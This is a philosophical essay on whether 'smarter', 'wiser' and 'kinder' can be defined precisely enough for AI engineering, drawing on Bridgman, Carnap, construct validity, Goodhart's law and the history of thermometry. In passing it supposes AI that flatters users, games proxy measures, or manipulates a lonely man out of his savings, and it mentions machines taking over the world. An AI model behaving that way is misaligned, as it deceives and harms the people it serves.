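# Can intelligence, wisdom and benevolence be made precise enough for engineering?

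## What it would mean to make "smarter", "wiser" and "kinder" precise

People have long compared one another's intelligence, wisdom and benevolence, and those who build artificial intelligence (AI) now compare machines in the same ways, both with one another and with human beings. None of the three words has an agreed definition. Some critics conclude that "smarter", "wiser" and "kinder" cannot guide engineering, because an engineer has to know what would count as success. Others have tried to measure something under these names. Psychologists have used tests of intelligence and wisdom, mathematicians have used formulas, economists have used a relation they call "more altruistic than", and lawyers have used clauses in contracts. Whether such attempts succeed depends partly on what a measure is expected to do. Philosophers of science and designers of psychological tests have developed most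 of the vocabulary for discussing that question.

In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that the machine could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good had to add that condition separately because his definition doesn't include kindness. He suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world had been estimated at £100,000 million, but warned that "the sign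 is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value could be negative.

A later definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes wisdom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts "general wisdom and social skills" among those fields. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This definition also leaves out benevolence, since someone with excellent social skills can use them to deceive people.

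### Being intelligent and being more intelligent

Good and Bostrom both define their machine by comparing it with people, without first settling what it takes to be intelligent at all. There is nothing wrong with that, because a comparative, a relation of the form "x is more F than y", can hold even where no threshold for being F exists. For example, nobody has fixed the height at which a person becomes tall, but two people can stand back to back to find out who is taller. Whether we set the cut-off for "tall" at 180 or 190 centimetres makes no difference to the result.

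An engineer who wants to improve a system often needs only a comparative, such as "smarter". They can change something, compare the new version with the old one, keep the better one, and repeat, without deciding whether either version is intelligent. A threshold is needed when something has to happen at a particular point, for example when a legal duty begins once a system counts as superintelligent.

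"Smarter" can be used without setting a threshold for "smart", but it is still hard to make precise. "Taller" compares a single length, whereas a new system may be better than its predecessor at algebra and worse at judging a customer's mood, so it is unclear which of them is smarter.

### Three ways to fix a vague term

The most familiar remedy is a dictionary definition, which explains a word using other words. Good mentions in passing a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. A learner of English can learn from this roughly how to use the word, but an engineer cannot use it to decide whether a system that adapts quickly to new games is smarter than one that adapts quickly to new languages.

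An operational definition gives the meaning of a term by the procedure used to measure it. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman came up with the idea for practical reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. His leading example in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) was length. To measure an object's length, we lay a rod on it so that their ends coincide, mark where the rod's other end falls, move the rod up to the mark, and repeat, counting as we go. The count is the length, and on this view the concept of length is nothing more than this procedure.

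Bridgman accepted the odd consequence that two procedures make two concepts. A surveyor who measures a distance with a theodolite relies on light and Euclidean geometry, so strictly speaking the result needs a different name from the length measured with a rod. People can use one name for both because the two procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever anyone can carry out both.

Psychologists took up the method eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, and Edwin Boring had already equated intelligence with what the tests test. But if a test defines intelligence, it is valid by convention, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it is a good test of intelligence. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that a separate concept for every procedure would produce endless concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that equating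 meaning with operations went too far. Tolman's practice holds up better than that doctrine, because he only needed something he could control in an experiment and did not deny that hunger was a feeling. On this more modest reading, an operational definition picks out an indicator, which may turn out to be a bad one.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a similar one that is exact and more useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". Astronomers had discovered new objects orbiting the Sun and did not know whether to call them planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto did not meet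 this definition.

Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (roughly, figuring in many general laws) and simple. It may be less similar if that makes it more useful, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. Exactness is a matter of degree. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he held that how far to move from ordinary language depends on what is useful in the given case. He also noticed that concepts in the history of science often develop from a classification ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a number of degrees.

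Trying to make a word precise sometimes shows that it has two meanings. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is probable given the evidence, P(H | E) > t for some threshold t, or that the evidence has made H more probable than it was, P(H | E) > P(H). Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. This paradox comes from mixing the two meanings, and Carnap himself mixed them in parts of the first edition of his book on probability. "Smarter" could easily have two meanings as well, such as knowing more and learning faster.

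The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language, so nothing is lost when they disappear. That answer is good enough for the redefinition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, but it is less satisfying for kindness. Someone who asks for a kinder machine has a real complaint if it is kinder only in a newly stipulated sense that differs from the ordinary one. Whether the two senses differ has to be checked case by case.

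### Orders, scales and validity

In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements into scale types, which differ in what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale shows only order, like the hardness numbers of minerals. An interval scale also shows the size of differences, like degrees Celsius. A ratio scale shows ratios too, like length in metres. "System A is smarter than system B" needs only an ordinal scale, "A improved as much this year as last" needs an interval scale, and "A is twice as smart as B" needs a ratio scale. The version of Stevens's table printed in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal. It lists standard scores, which place a person relative to the average of a group, as interval, but with a question mark.

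The question mark matters when someone averages scores. Suppose that A scores 1 and 5 on two tests and B scores 2 and 3. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If the scores are only ordinal, we can replace the 5 with 3.5, because that keeps every score in the same order. A's mean then drops to 2.25, below B's. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise the use of Stevens's types to guide the design of statistical software. We can accept that criticism and still use the types to check which assumptions a statement about scores depends on.

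A partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For example, "is an ancestor of" ranks a grandmother and her grandson but not two cousins. Precision itself may be a partial order. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap sympathised with the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess's account, on which one expression is more precise than another if its admissible readings are some, but not all, of the other's. This account doesn't rank two expressions that share some readings if each also has readings the other lacks.

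Partial orders often come from dominance. Option x dominates option y if it is at least as good in every respect (xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i) and better in at least one (xᵢ > yᵢ for some i). For example, a laptop dominates its rival if it is faster and lighter at the same price, and we can say this without deciding how much speed is worth how much weight. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes every human being in every intellectual respect. The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on this definition because such a machine must also be better at designing machines, whereas a machine that was only better on average might be a poor designer.

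Dominance often fails to rank two systems. If two systems are compared in k respects, and which one leads in each respect is like a separate coin toss, the chance that one of them leads in all k is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That is one half for two respects and 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is much higher if abilities tend to rise and fall together, so how useful dominance is in practice depends heavily on how correlated they are. Ranking the remaining pairs requires aggregation, which combines rankings or scores in several respects into one overall ranking, and somebody has to choose and defend the weights.

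A complete ranking can still rank the wrong thing. Psychologists use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as intelligence, that they cannot observe directly and have to infer from performance or behaviour. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended construct. An arithmetic test made up of long word problems has low construct validity if the pupils who fail can do the sums but read slowly.

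The term "construct validity" goes back to a committee of the American Psychological Association that tried in the early 1950s to specify what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea and contrast it with a simpler kind of study, in which the investigator gives people the test, independently measures what it should predict, and computes the correlation. For example, an air force can compare applicants' scores with their later flying. Wisdom has no such agreed measure, so the investigator has to state what else should be true of wiser people and test that whole web of predictions, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack says that few researchers follow their advice to quantify such a network, and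 concludes that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### What "precise enough for engineering" demands

Engineers use a measure to choose between designs, to check one another's claims and, in machine learning, to steer automatic improvement. These uses suggest four requirements. A measure should give a definite result, different people who apply it should get results that agree, those results should predict behaviour outside the test, and the measure should remain valid when systems are optimised to score well on it.

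The measure needs to give determinate verdicts only on comparisons that actually arise, so it need not rank a bee against a human. For a team that only compares this month's version of a system with last month's, a partial order is enough, provided it leaves few of those pairs unranked.

Agreement means that people who measure the same systems independently reach the same ranking. If five judges each name a different chatbot as the kindest, an engineer can do little with their verdicts. When two laboratories use different procedures, Bridgman's condition requires their results to match wherever both procedures work.

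It is easy to define a measure that compares any two systems and gives everyone the same result. Counting the letters in each system's name does this, since it ranks the two or declares a tie, and everyone who can count will agree. But the count doesn't meet a further requirement, that a higher score should go with something that matters and that the test did not contain, as a better result on a driving test should go with fewer accidents. Carnap's fruitfulness and the psychologists' construct validity both bear on this requirement, and an operational definition alone does nothing to meet it.

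A measure is robust to optimisation if it still tracks the intended quality when someone selects or trains a system to score well. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart's original observation, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This happens because most measures are proxies for what people want. The score can be written as M = G + E, where G is the quality wanted and E is everything else that raises the score. The top scorer in a large pool will tend to have a high E as well as a high G. If G and E are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, on average only half of the top scorer's lead over the mean comes from G.

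Half may be tolerable, but training can make things worse by changing how G and E are related. If E is easier to raise than G, training will tend to raise E, and a better score may then bring no improvement in G, or even a loss. Good had noticed a case of this in chess, where a program could beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, "a hollow victory". He favoured shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorised openings useless without changing the principles of the game. Carnap's list does not require E to keep tracking G under training, understandably, since Pluto cannot change its orbit to meet a definition of "planet".

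A concept can meet all four requirements and still have fuzzy edges, as length does. Bridgman describes trying to measure ever more accurately with a stack of machinists' gauge blocks. The dirt between the blocks has to be removed, then a film of moisture, then a film of gas, until the work must continue in a vacuum. At about that point the atomic structure of the blocks begins to matter. They have no definite boundaries, and their length is "a hazy thing". Machinists still use gauge blocks because the haze is far smaller than the tolerance on any part they make. Similarly, the fact that we can imagine two minds nobody could rank is a weak objection to "smarter" or "kinder". The objection becomes serious if the unrankable pairs are ordinary ones, such as two versions of a system that an engineer has to choose between.

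## The objection that these words cannot be defined

People who say that nobody can define intelligence, and that the word therefore cannot guide engineering, may mean any of four things: that experts have never agreed on a definition, that the word explains and predicts nothing, that intelligence is not a single quantity, or that calling something intelligent expresses a value judgement, which no measurement can settle. Critics often treat these as one complaint, but they have different consequences. If correct, some would only mean that some pairs of minds cannot be ranked, while others would rule out even a comparison between Albert Einstein and a toddler. Most of the debate is about intelligence, but the complaints apply at least as well to wisdom and kindness.

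### The lack of an agreed definition

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test" in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 article for the *New Republic*. The essayist Mike Brock, in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), thinks that Boring "conceded the whole game", because psychologists could score the tests but nobody could say what the scores measured.

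Boring meant the remark as a starting point. He had noticed that people's scores on an intelligence test vary greatly, don't change much when they take it again, and put them in roughly the same order as a different test does. He proposed to call whatever lay behind this "intelligence" until "further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Psychologists would extend it by comparing the scores with other things people can do. For example, some competent army surgeons had scored low, which Boring took as a reminder that the tests measure only one factor among many in mental life. He also wished psychologists had chosen a more technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

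Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71 broader definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some of them conflict in particular cases. Roger Schank defined intelligence as getting better over time, and Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. A chess program that beats every human player but has stopped learning is intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by Schank's.

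Legg and Hutter nevertheless think it is too pessimistic to conclude that a full definition is impossible. Many of the definitions describe an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal there, and can adapt to other goals and environments. They combine these features into their own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Some of the older definitions don't fit it, such as Arthur Jensen's, which identified intelligence with a general factor that runs through all types of performance. Legg and Hutter's definition is best seen as an explication in Carnap's sense, since it stays close to most of the older definitions but was not already a consensus.

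A builder may not need a consensus anyway. In *Is Intelligence a Meaningful Concept?*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that people made fire before they understood combustion, and that a forest fire burns you whether or not you understand it. They use "intelligence" as a label for something we can observe but do not yet understand. Over thirty years, humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none, so something about human brains accounts for the difference, even if nobody can say exactly what.

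This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we have to define intelligence before we can build it, or before it can harm us. But people who made fire could see whether they had succeeded and which of two fires was bigger. Someone trying to make a chatbot kinder has no such obvious sign, since a chatbot that merely flatters people may look just as kind. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Without a Theory of Intelligence* (2026), expects a theory of intelligence to come after the tool, as germ theory came after the microscope. He thinks AI will let us run experiments on whole and partial minds that we cannot run on ourselves.

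Some people even take disagreement over a definition as a sign of progress. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people describe as AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* (2025), a post on the web forum LessWrong, compares approaching AGI to planning a holiday in New York. While the travellers are far away, they easily agree to buy tickets to New York. As the holiday gets closer, they start to argue about whether they meant the state or the city, and then about which Broadway theatre. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar comparison to a drive towards the San Francisco Bay Area, in which the destination becomes more ambiguous as the car approaches. Whether the driver means San Francisco or San Jose makes little difference in Denver, because both are to the west, but it determines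 whether the journey is over once the car reaches San Jose.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that disagreement about an event doesn't show that the event is near. Someone who defines AGI as AI that builds Dyson spheres, which are vast structures for collecting a star's energy, has no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon just because other people are arguing about AGI. The commenter is right that disagreement is evidence, at most, of how close we are to what people on average mean by the term. The travel analogy is more useful for showing that some comparisons are clear even without an agreed definition. An ambiguous destination such as the Bay Area makes it hard to say when a traveller has arrived, or which of two travellers who have nearly arrived is closer, but a car in Nevada is still clearly closer than one in Denver.

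### Whether "intelligence" explains anything

*The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), by a LessWrong member with the pseudonym XiXiDu, argues that calling something intelligent tells us nothing about what it will do. This would undermine even clear-cut comparisons if it were true. XiXiDu proposed two ways to check. The first is to delete the word from a sentence and see whether anything is lost. The prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world seems to tell us no more than the prediction that it will invent nanotechnology and take over the world. The second is to replace "intelligence" with "magic" and see whether the sentence still fits exactly the same outcomes. XiXiDu had no objection to saying that a machine sorts a list by a particular algorithm, such as quicksort, because we can examine the algorithm.

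The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about program code in 1976. As Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott mocked researchers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary of McDermott's paper describes them as names for what you would like the program to do, rather than what it does.

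Mitchell thinks that AI researchers do the same when they name tests. By 2021, machines had outscored people on tests including the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset", and newspapers announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. In Mitchell's view, these tests covered only very limited versions of the skills in their names, and many of them let machines succeed by learning statistical shortcuts. McDermott's remedy works here too. We can call the test G0034 and ask whether a system that scores higher on it is also better at anything else, which is the question of construct validity.

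Brock raises this objection to predictions of superintelligence. Bostrom said in a 2015 interview that our power over other animals comes from our intelligence, so machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us. His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), Brock replies that the example illustrates helplessness but doesn't show which capacities would put us in the same position. Answering that the machine will be "much smarter" relies on the same word that nobody has explained.

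Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, would like to replace the word "intelligence". In *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is* (2025), published by the investment firm Pebblebed, he says that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that lets us prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. "Hardness" sounds less technical but has an exact meaning. A problem is hard if there are very strong theoretical grounds to doubt that any computer can solve it efficiently, however clever its program is. One example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Adams suggests that we could use hard problems to confine even a superintelligent machine, much as cryptographers use them to keep out eavesdroppers.

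Hardness limits what any machine can do, but it cannot replace the word "smarter". It is a property of problems, and the same problems are hard for every machine, so we can't use it to judge which of two machines is better. Delivery companies plan good routes without finding the shortest ones, and one company's software can still be better than another's. Adams is also wrong that nobody has a mathematical concept to offer, since Legg and Hutter had turned their definition into a formula before he wrote, though engineers may not be able to use it.

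The writer Scott Alexander, then using the name Yvain, gave the most direct reply to XiXiDu in a comment on the post, where he compared "intelligent" with "fast". If someone says that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we learn that it didn't win because of a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. We could explain the speed further by describing the cheetah's muscles and metabolism, but the first explanation is already informative. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out luck, better weapons or overwhelming numbers as the reason he won.

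Another member asked how we could tell that it wasn't luck. Suppose a general wins four even battles in a row. One in sixteen average generals will do that by chance, since (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. If we thought beforehand that the general was equally likely to be brilliant or average, and brilliant generals always win, the four wins raise the probability that this one is brilliant to 16/17, or about 94%. If only one general in a hundred is brilliant, the same wins raise it to only about 14%. Even a brilliant general may have a talent for battles that doesn't help with anything else.

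Alexander replied that a dog would make a terrible general, chess player, mathematician, writer, politician and chef. Training wouldn't help much, because a dog learns nothing about strategy from hearing someone read Clausewitz's *On War* aloud. "A human is smarter than a dog" therefore lets us predict the results of many contests we have not yet held. If we replace "smarter" with "more magical", we have no idea which contests to look at. This seems to me decisive against the claim that the word has no predictive value.

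XiXiDu then narrowed the complaint in *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, accepting that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power but denying that anyone can use it to estimate how likely an AI is to have an advantage over us, or how large that advantage would be. The post compares the word with "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. According to Ron Moore, a former writer for the series, the writers solved plot problems by having a character "tech the tech", and consultants filled in the scientific words later. A commenter answered that a useless statement can still have a meaning. If you ask where your keys are, being told that they exist doesn't help you find them, but you would be alarmed to hear that they don't.

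The narrower complaint is correct. "Smarter than" gives a ranking, which doesn't show how large the gaps are. A human beats a dog at chess every time, but it doesn't follow that a machine somewhat smarter than us could take over the world. Anyone arguing that it could has to say what the machine could do and how, as Brock demands.

### One scale or many

Brock mainly objects that people talk about intelligence as if it came in amounts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In an essay on the future of AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 with a smart high schooler, and expected AGI by 2027 if the straight-line trends continued. Both assume a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence.

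Brock takes his standard from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that the instances of a quantity must be ordered and add up, so that a larger amount consists of smaller ones. Length meets this standard, because two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Michell charged that psychologists started assigning numbers to mental attributes without first finding out whether those attributes have this structure. The journalist Walter Lippmann, in *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), had already warned that the numbers make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a foot rule. He wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, whether in soldiers, bricks or molecules of chlorine.

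Brock's complaint counts against claims about amounts of intelligence, but "smarter than" needs only an order. His own example, the Mohs scale, shows that an order can be useful. The scale ranks minerals by which ones can scratch the others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Although the steps are unequal, the ranking still shows that diamond will scratch the other two.

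It may not even be possible to rank minds on a single scale. Kelly has argued that intelligence has more than one dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept", as *The New Atlantis* reports with approval. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took a subtler view in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He saw no limit to the degree of intelligence a computer could attain, but argued that because a computer learns from a different experience of the world, its intelligence must always remain "alien" to human intelligence in some human affairs. On this view, a machine could keep getting smarter without getting any better at understanding, for example, what it is like to lose a parent.

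The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), argue against any single score for general intelligence. To construct one, we would divide cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type should count, measure how well a system does at each, and combine the results into one number. We might add a rule that gives a low total to any system that is hopeless at something important. Suppose this procedure, Model X, gives a system a score of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Since we have no good reason to prefer either model, the score is arbitrary and its precision is artificial.

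Suppose three systems are each scored out of ten on mathematics, reading and handling objects. Model X gives these scores weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and Model Y gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| System | Mathematics | Reading | Handling objects | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

A beats B under Model X and loses to it under Model Y, so we cannot tell from the two models which is smarter. But C comes last under both, and would under any positive weights, because A and B dominate it. We may also be able to rank A and B. If handling objects has weight *t* and the other two tasks share the rest equally, A scores 9 − 6*t* and B scores 6 + 2*t*, so A is ahead whenever *t* is less than 0.375. If every plausible model gives handling objects less weight than that, A comes first under all of them.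 Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument therefore depends on how far plausible models differ, and they assert but do not prove that the difference will always be large.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the table leaves out too many tasks. Humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and on a complete list of possible tasks almost every system will be better than its rivals at something. But a comparison can still hold despite a few exceptions if they carry little weight in any plausible model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this kind of comparison themselves when they say that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

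Alexander explains why such comparisons are common. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson* (2023), he describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, and has a stronger grip. One word can cover all these claims because they will probably all be true or all be false. But if we compare Tyson with the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, one might win at boxing and the other lift more, and then there may be no fact about who is stronger. Similarly, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

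Alexander also concedes that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had no correlation with grip strength, and neither had any with winning fights. If mental abilities were similarly unrelated, the objection that intelligence has many dimensions could undermine even clear-cut comparisons. This is a small risk for humans, because their scores on different mental tests are correlated about as strongly as the grip strengths of their two hands. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that "superintelligence" is a coherent concept, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who disagrees with him. But as Sarah Constantin pointed out in reply to Pinker, Pinker himself has defended the general factor, a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between test scores.

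It is less certain that different abilities go together in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors in others, and they warn that a correlation found in one species need not hold elsewhere. Alexander answers that GPT-4 beat GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both the verbal and the mathematical parts of an American college admission test, and that bigger models with more training data tend to improve at many things together. Both could be right, since abilities may improve together from one model to the next while the models' strengths and weaknesses still differ from those of people. It would then be easier to compare two models of the same family than to compare either with a person.

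The example of strength also shows how little a short test may capture. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), Lippmann imagined a committee that had to devise a one-hour test to measure every man's true athletic capacity for his whole career. He thought many intelligence testers claimed to do something at least as ambitious. Tyson would no doubt beat Alexander's grandmother on any such test, but we would be foolish to use it to choose between a golfer and a boxer.

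### Measurement and value judgements

Whoever chooses the weights in Model X may be expressing their own values. Several of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection refer to values openly. Howard Gardner defined an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that are "valued within one or more cultural settings", and George Stoddard included "social value" in a list of what makes an activity intelligent. On Gardner's definition, a person could become less intelligent because a culture stopped valuing what they do. Brock finds this absurd when the value is economic, since a translator who earns less because of machine translation has not lost any intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see a bias towards our own species, and ask why apes are not the standard for general intelligence.

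The philosopher Sasha Mudd thinks intelligence involves values in a deeper way. According to Stephen Downes's (2026) summary of Mudd's essay *Why Real Intelligence Is Something More Than Optimisation*, AI researchers who equate intelligence with optimisation agree with David Hume that reason serves goals that come from elsewhere. Immanuel Kant held that we also use reason to judge which goals are rational. If Kant was right, a machine that is very good at pursuing a terrible goal lacks part of intelligence, and we cannot score its intelligence without judging the goal. Downes admires the essay but disagrees with its conclusion. The philosopher Tim Crane, whom Alex Arnold interviewed for *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), thinks arguments about intelligence hide other arguments we should be having.

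An engineer can avoid most of this by choosing a narrower meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" for the ability to predict and steer the world, whatever the direction, and anyone who prefers Kant's meaning can call what this leaves out "wisdom". Then we can fix a goal, however terrible, and observe which of two machines is better at reaching it. The value judgement is now made in choosing the goal, so people who hate the goal can still agree on which machine is better at reaching it.

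This doesn't work for kindness, because we also want to know which goals are good. For example, the computer scientist John McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy "cures" certain mental disorders too, and that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. If a trial had found that the machine greatly reduced patients' symptoms, both men could have accepted the finding and still disagreed about whether the machine had done the patients good.

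Even so, people with different values agree about many cases. A chatbot that talks a lonely man out of his savings is less kind than one that encourages him to phone his sister, whether we judge by his happiness, his freedom or his dignity. The complaint about value judgements would rule out such comparisons only if reasonable people's values had almost nothing in common, but it does rule out a complete ranking. If one chatbot tells people painful truths and another comforts them, some people will think the first kinder and others the second, and careful measurement of what the chatbots do may not settle the disagreement.

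## How "hotter than" became a measured quantity

Psychologists who hope to measure the mind often cite temperature as a precedent. People could tell hot from cold for thousands of years before anyone could say what temperature was. Instrument makers put numbers on thermometers more than two centuries before physicists defined temperature in a way that didn't depend on a particular liquid or gas. The best-known account of how this happened is *Inventing Temperature* (2004) by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science.

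### From the hand to the thermoscope

If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cold to the first hand and hot to the second. A metal block left outside on a winter night feels colder than a wooden one beside it, although their temperatures are the same. The physicist Norsen (2010) explains in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* that temperature is only one of several causes of felt warmth, including how well the object conducts heat and how warm your own hand is.

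*Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) describes the thermoscope, an ancient device that Galileo revived in the 1590s. A glass bulb of air sits on top of a tube that stands in water. When the bulb warms up, the air pushes the water down the tube. A thermoscope has no numbers, so it shows only which of two things is hotter. Even so, it could contradict the senses. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used one to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer.

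People came to trust the instrument over the hand, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with the hand. Norsen's explanation is that the first users compared like with like, such as two glasses of water or the breath of two patients. The other causes of felt warmth were then equal, so hand and instrument agreed. When people went on to compare unlike things, the two disagreed, and people gradually realised that the instrument was measuring something narrower than felt warmth. This changed the subject slightly, which was Strawson's complaint about explication, since you can't tell from the temperatures of the metal and wooden blocks which will feel colder.

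The thermoscope was open to the air, so a change in atmospheric pressure moved the water just as a change in temperature did. In 1654 Ferdinando II, Grand Duke of Tuscany, got rid of this error by using sealed tubes of alcohol.

### Finding something that stays the same

To put numbers on the tube, its maker needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Santorio Santorio, a professor of medicine at Padua, marked the water level when he packed snow around the bulb and again when he held a candle to it. Florentine glassblowers used snow and the hottest day in Florence. According to Machin, others used the melting point of butter or the temperature of a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*,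 NYU lecture notes on Chang's book). A 1754 thermometer in Utrecht has eighteen scales side by side so that its owner could convert between them.

Some scales ran backwards. Anders Celsius gave boiling water the number 0 and melting ice 100. That was harmless, because anyone can invert a scale without losing information. Using Florence's hottest day of the year as a fixed point was a more serious problem, because that day's temperature varies from year to year.

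Boiling water seemed a better fixed point, but when the Royal Society appointed a committee to standardize thermometry in 1776, the best thermometers still gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air was partly to blame. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to expel the air. The airless water reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Investigators had to work out the conditions under which boiling gave a fixed temperature, and they eventually found that the steam above boiling water, at a standard pressure, was steadier than the water itself.

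### The circle

Two fixed points do not settle the numbers between them. The obvious method is to mark 0 at melting ice and 100 at boiling water and divide the tube into a hundred equal parts. If h is the height of the liquid, this amounts to the formula

T = 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀).

The formula is correct only if the liquid expands evenly with temperature, and different liquids give different answers. According to figures from Chang's book, given in NYU's notes, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. Mercury and alcohol thermometers both show which of two baths is hotter, but they give different values for how much hotter it is. By the mercury thermometer, warming a bath from 0 to 50 is half the way to boiling, but by the water thermometer it is about a quarter. Near freezing, a water thermometer can even put two baths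 in the wrong order, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C and then expands.

To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would have to plot each liquid's height against the true temperature, but we can only find the true temperature with a thermometer we already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know a quantity X that we cannot observe, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, using a law X = f(Y). To test the law, we would need to know X independently.

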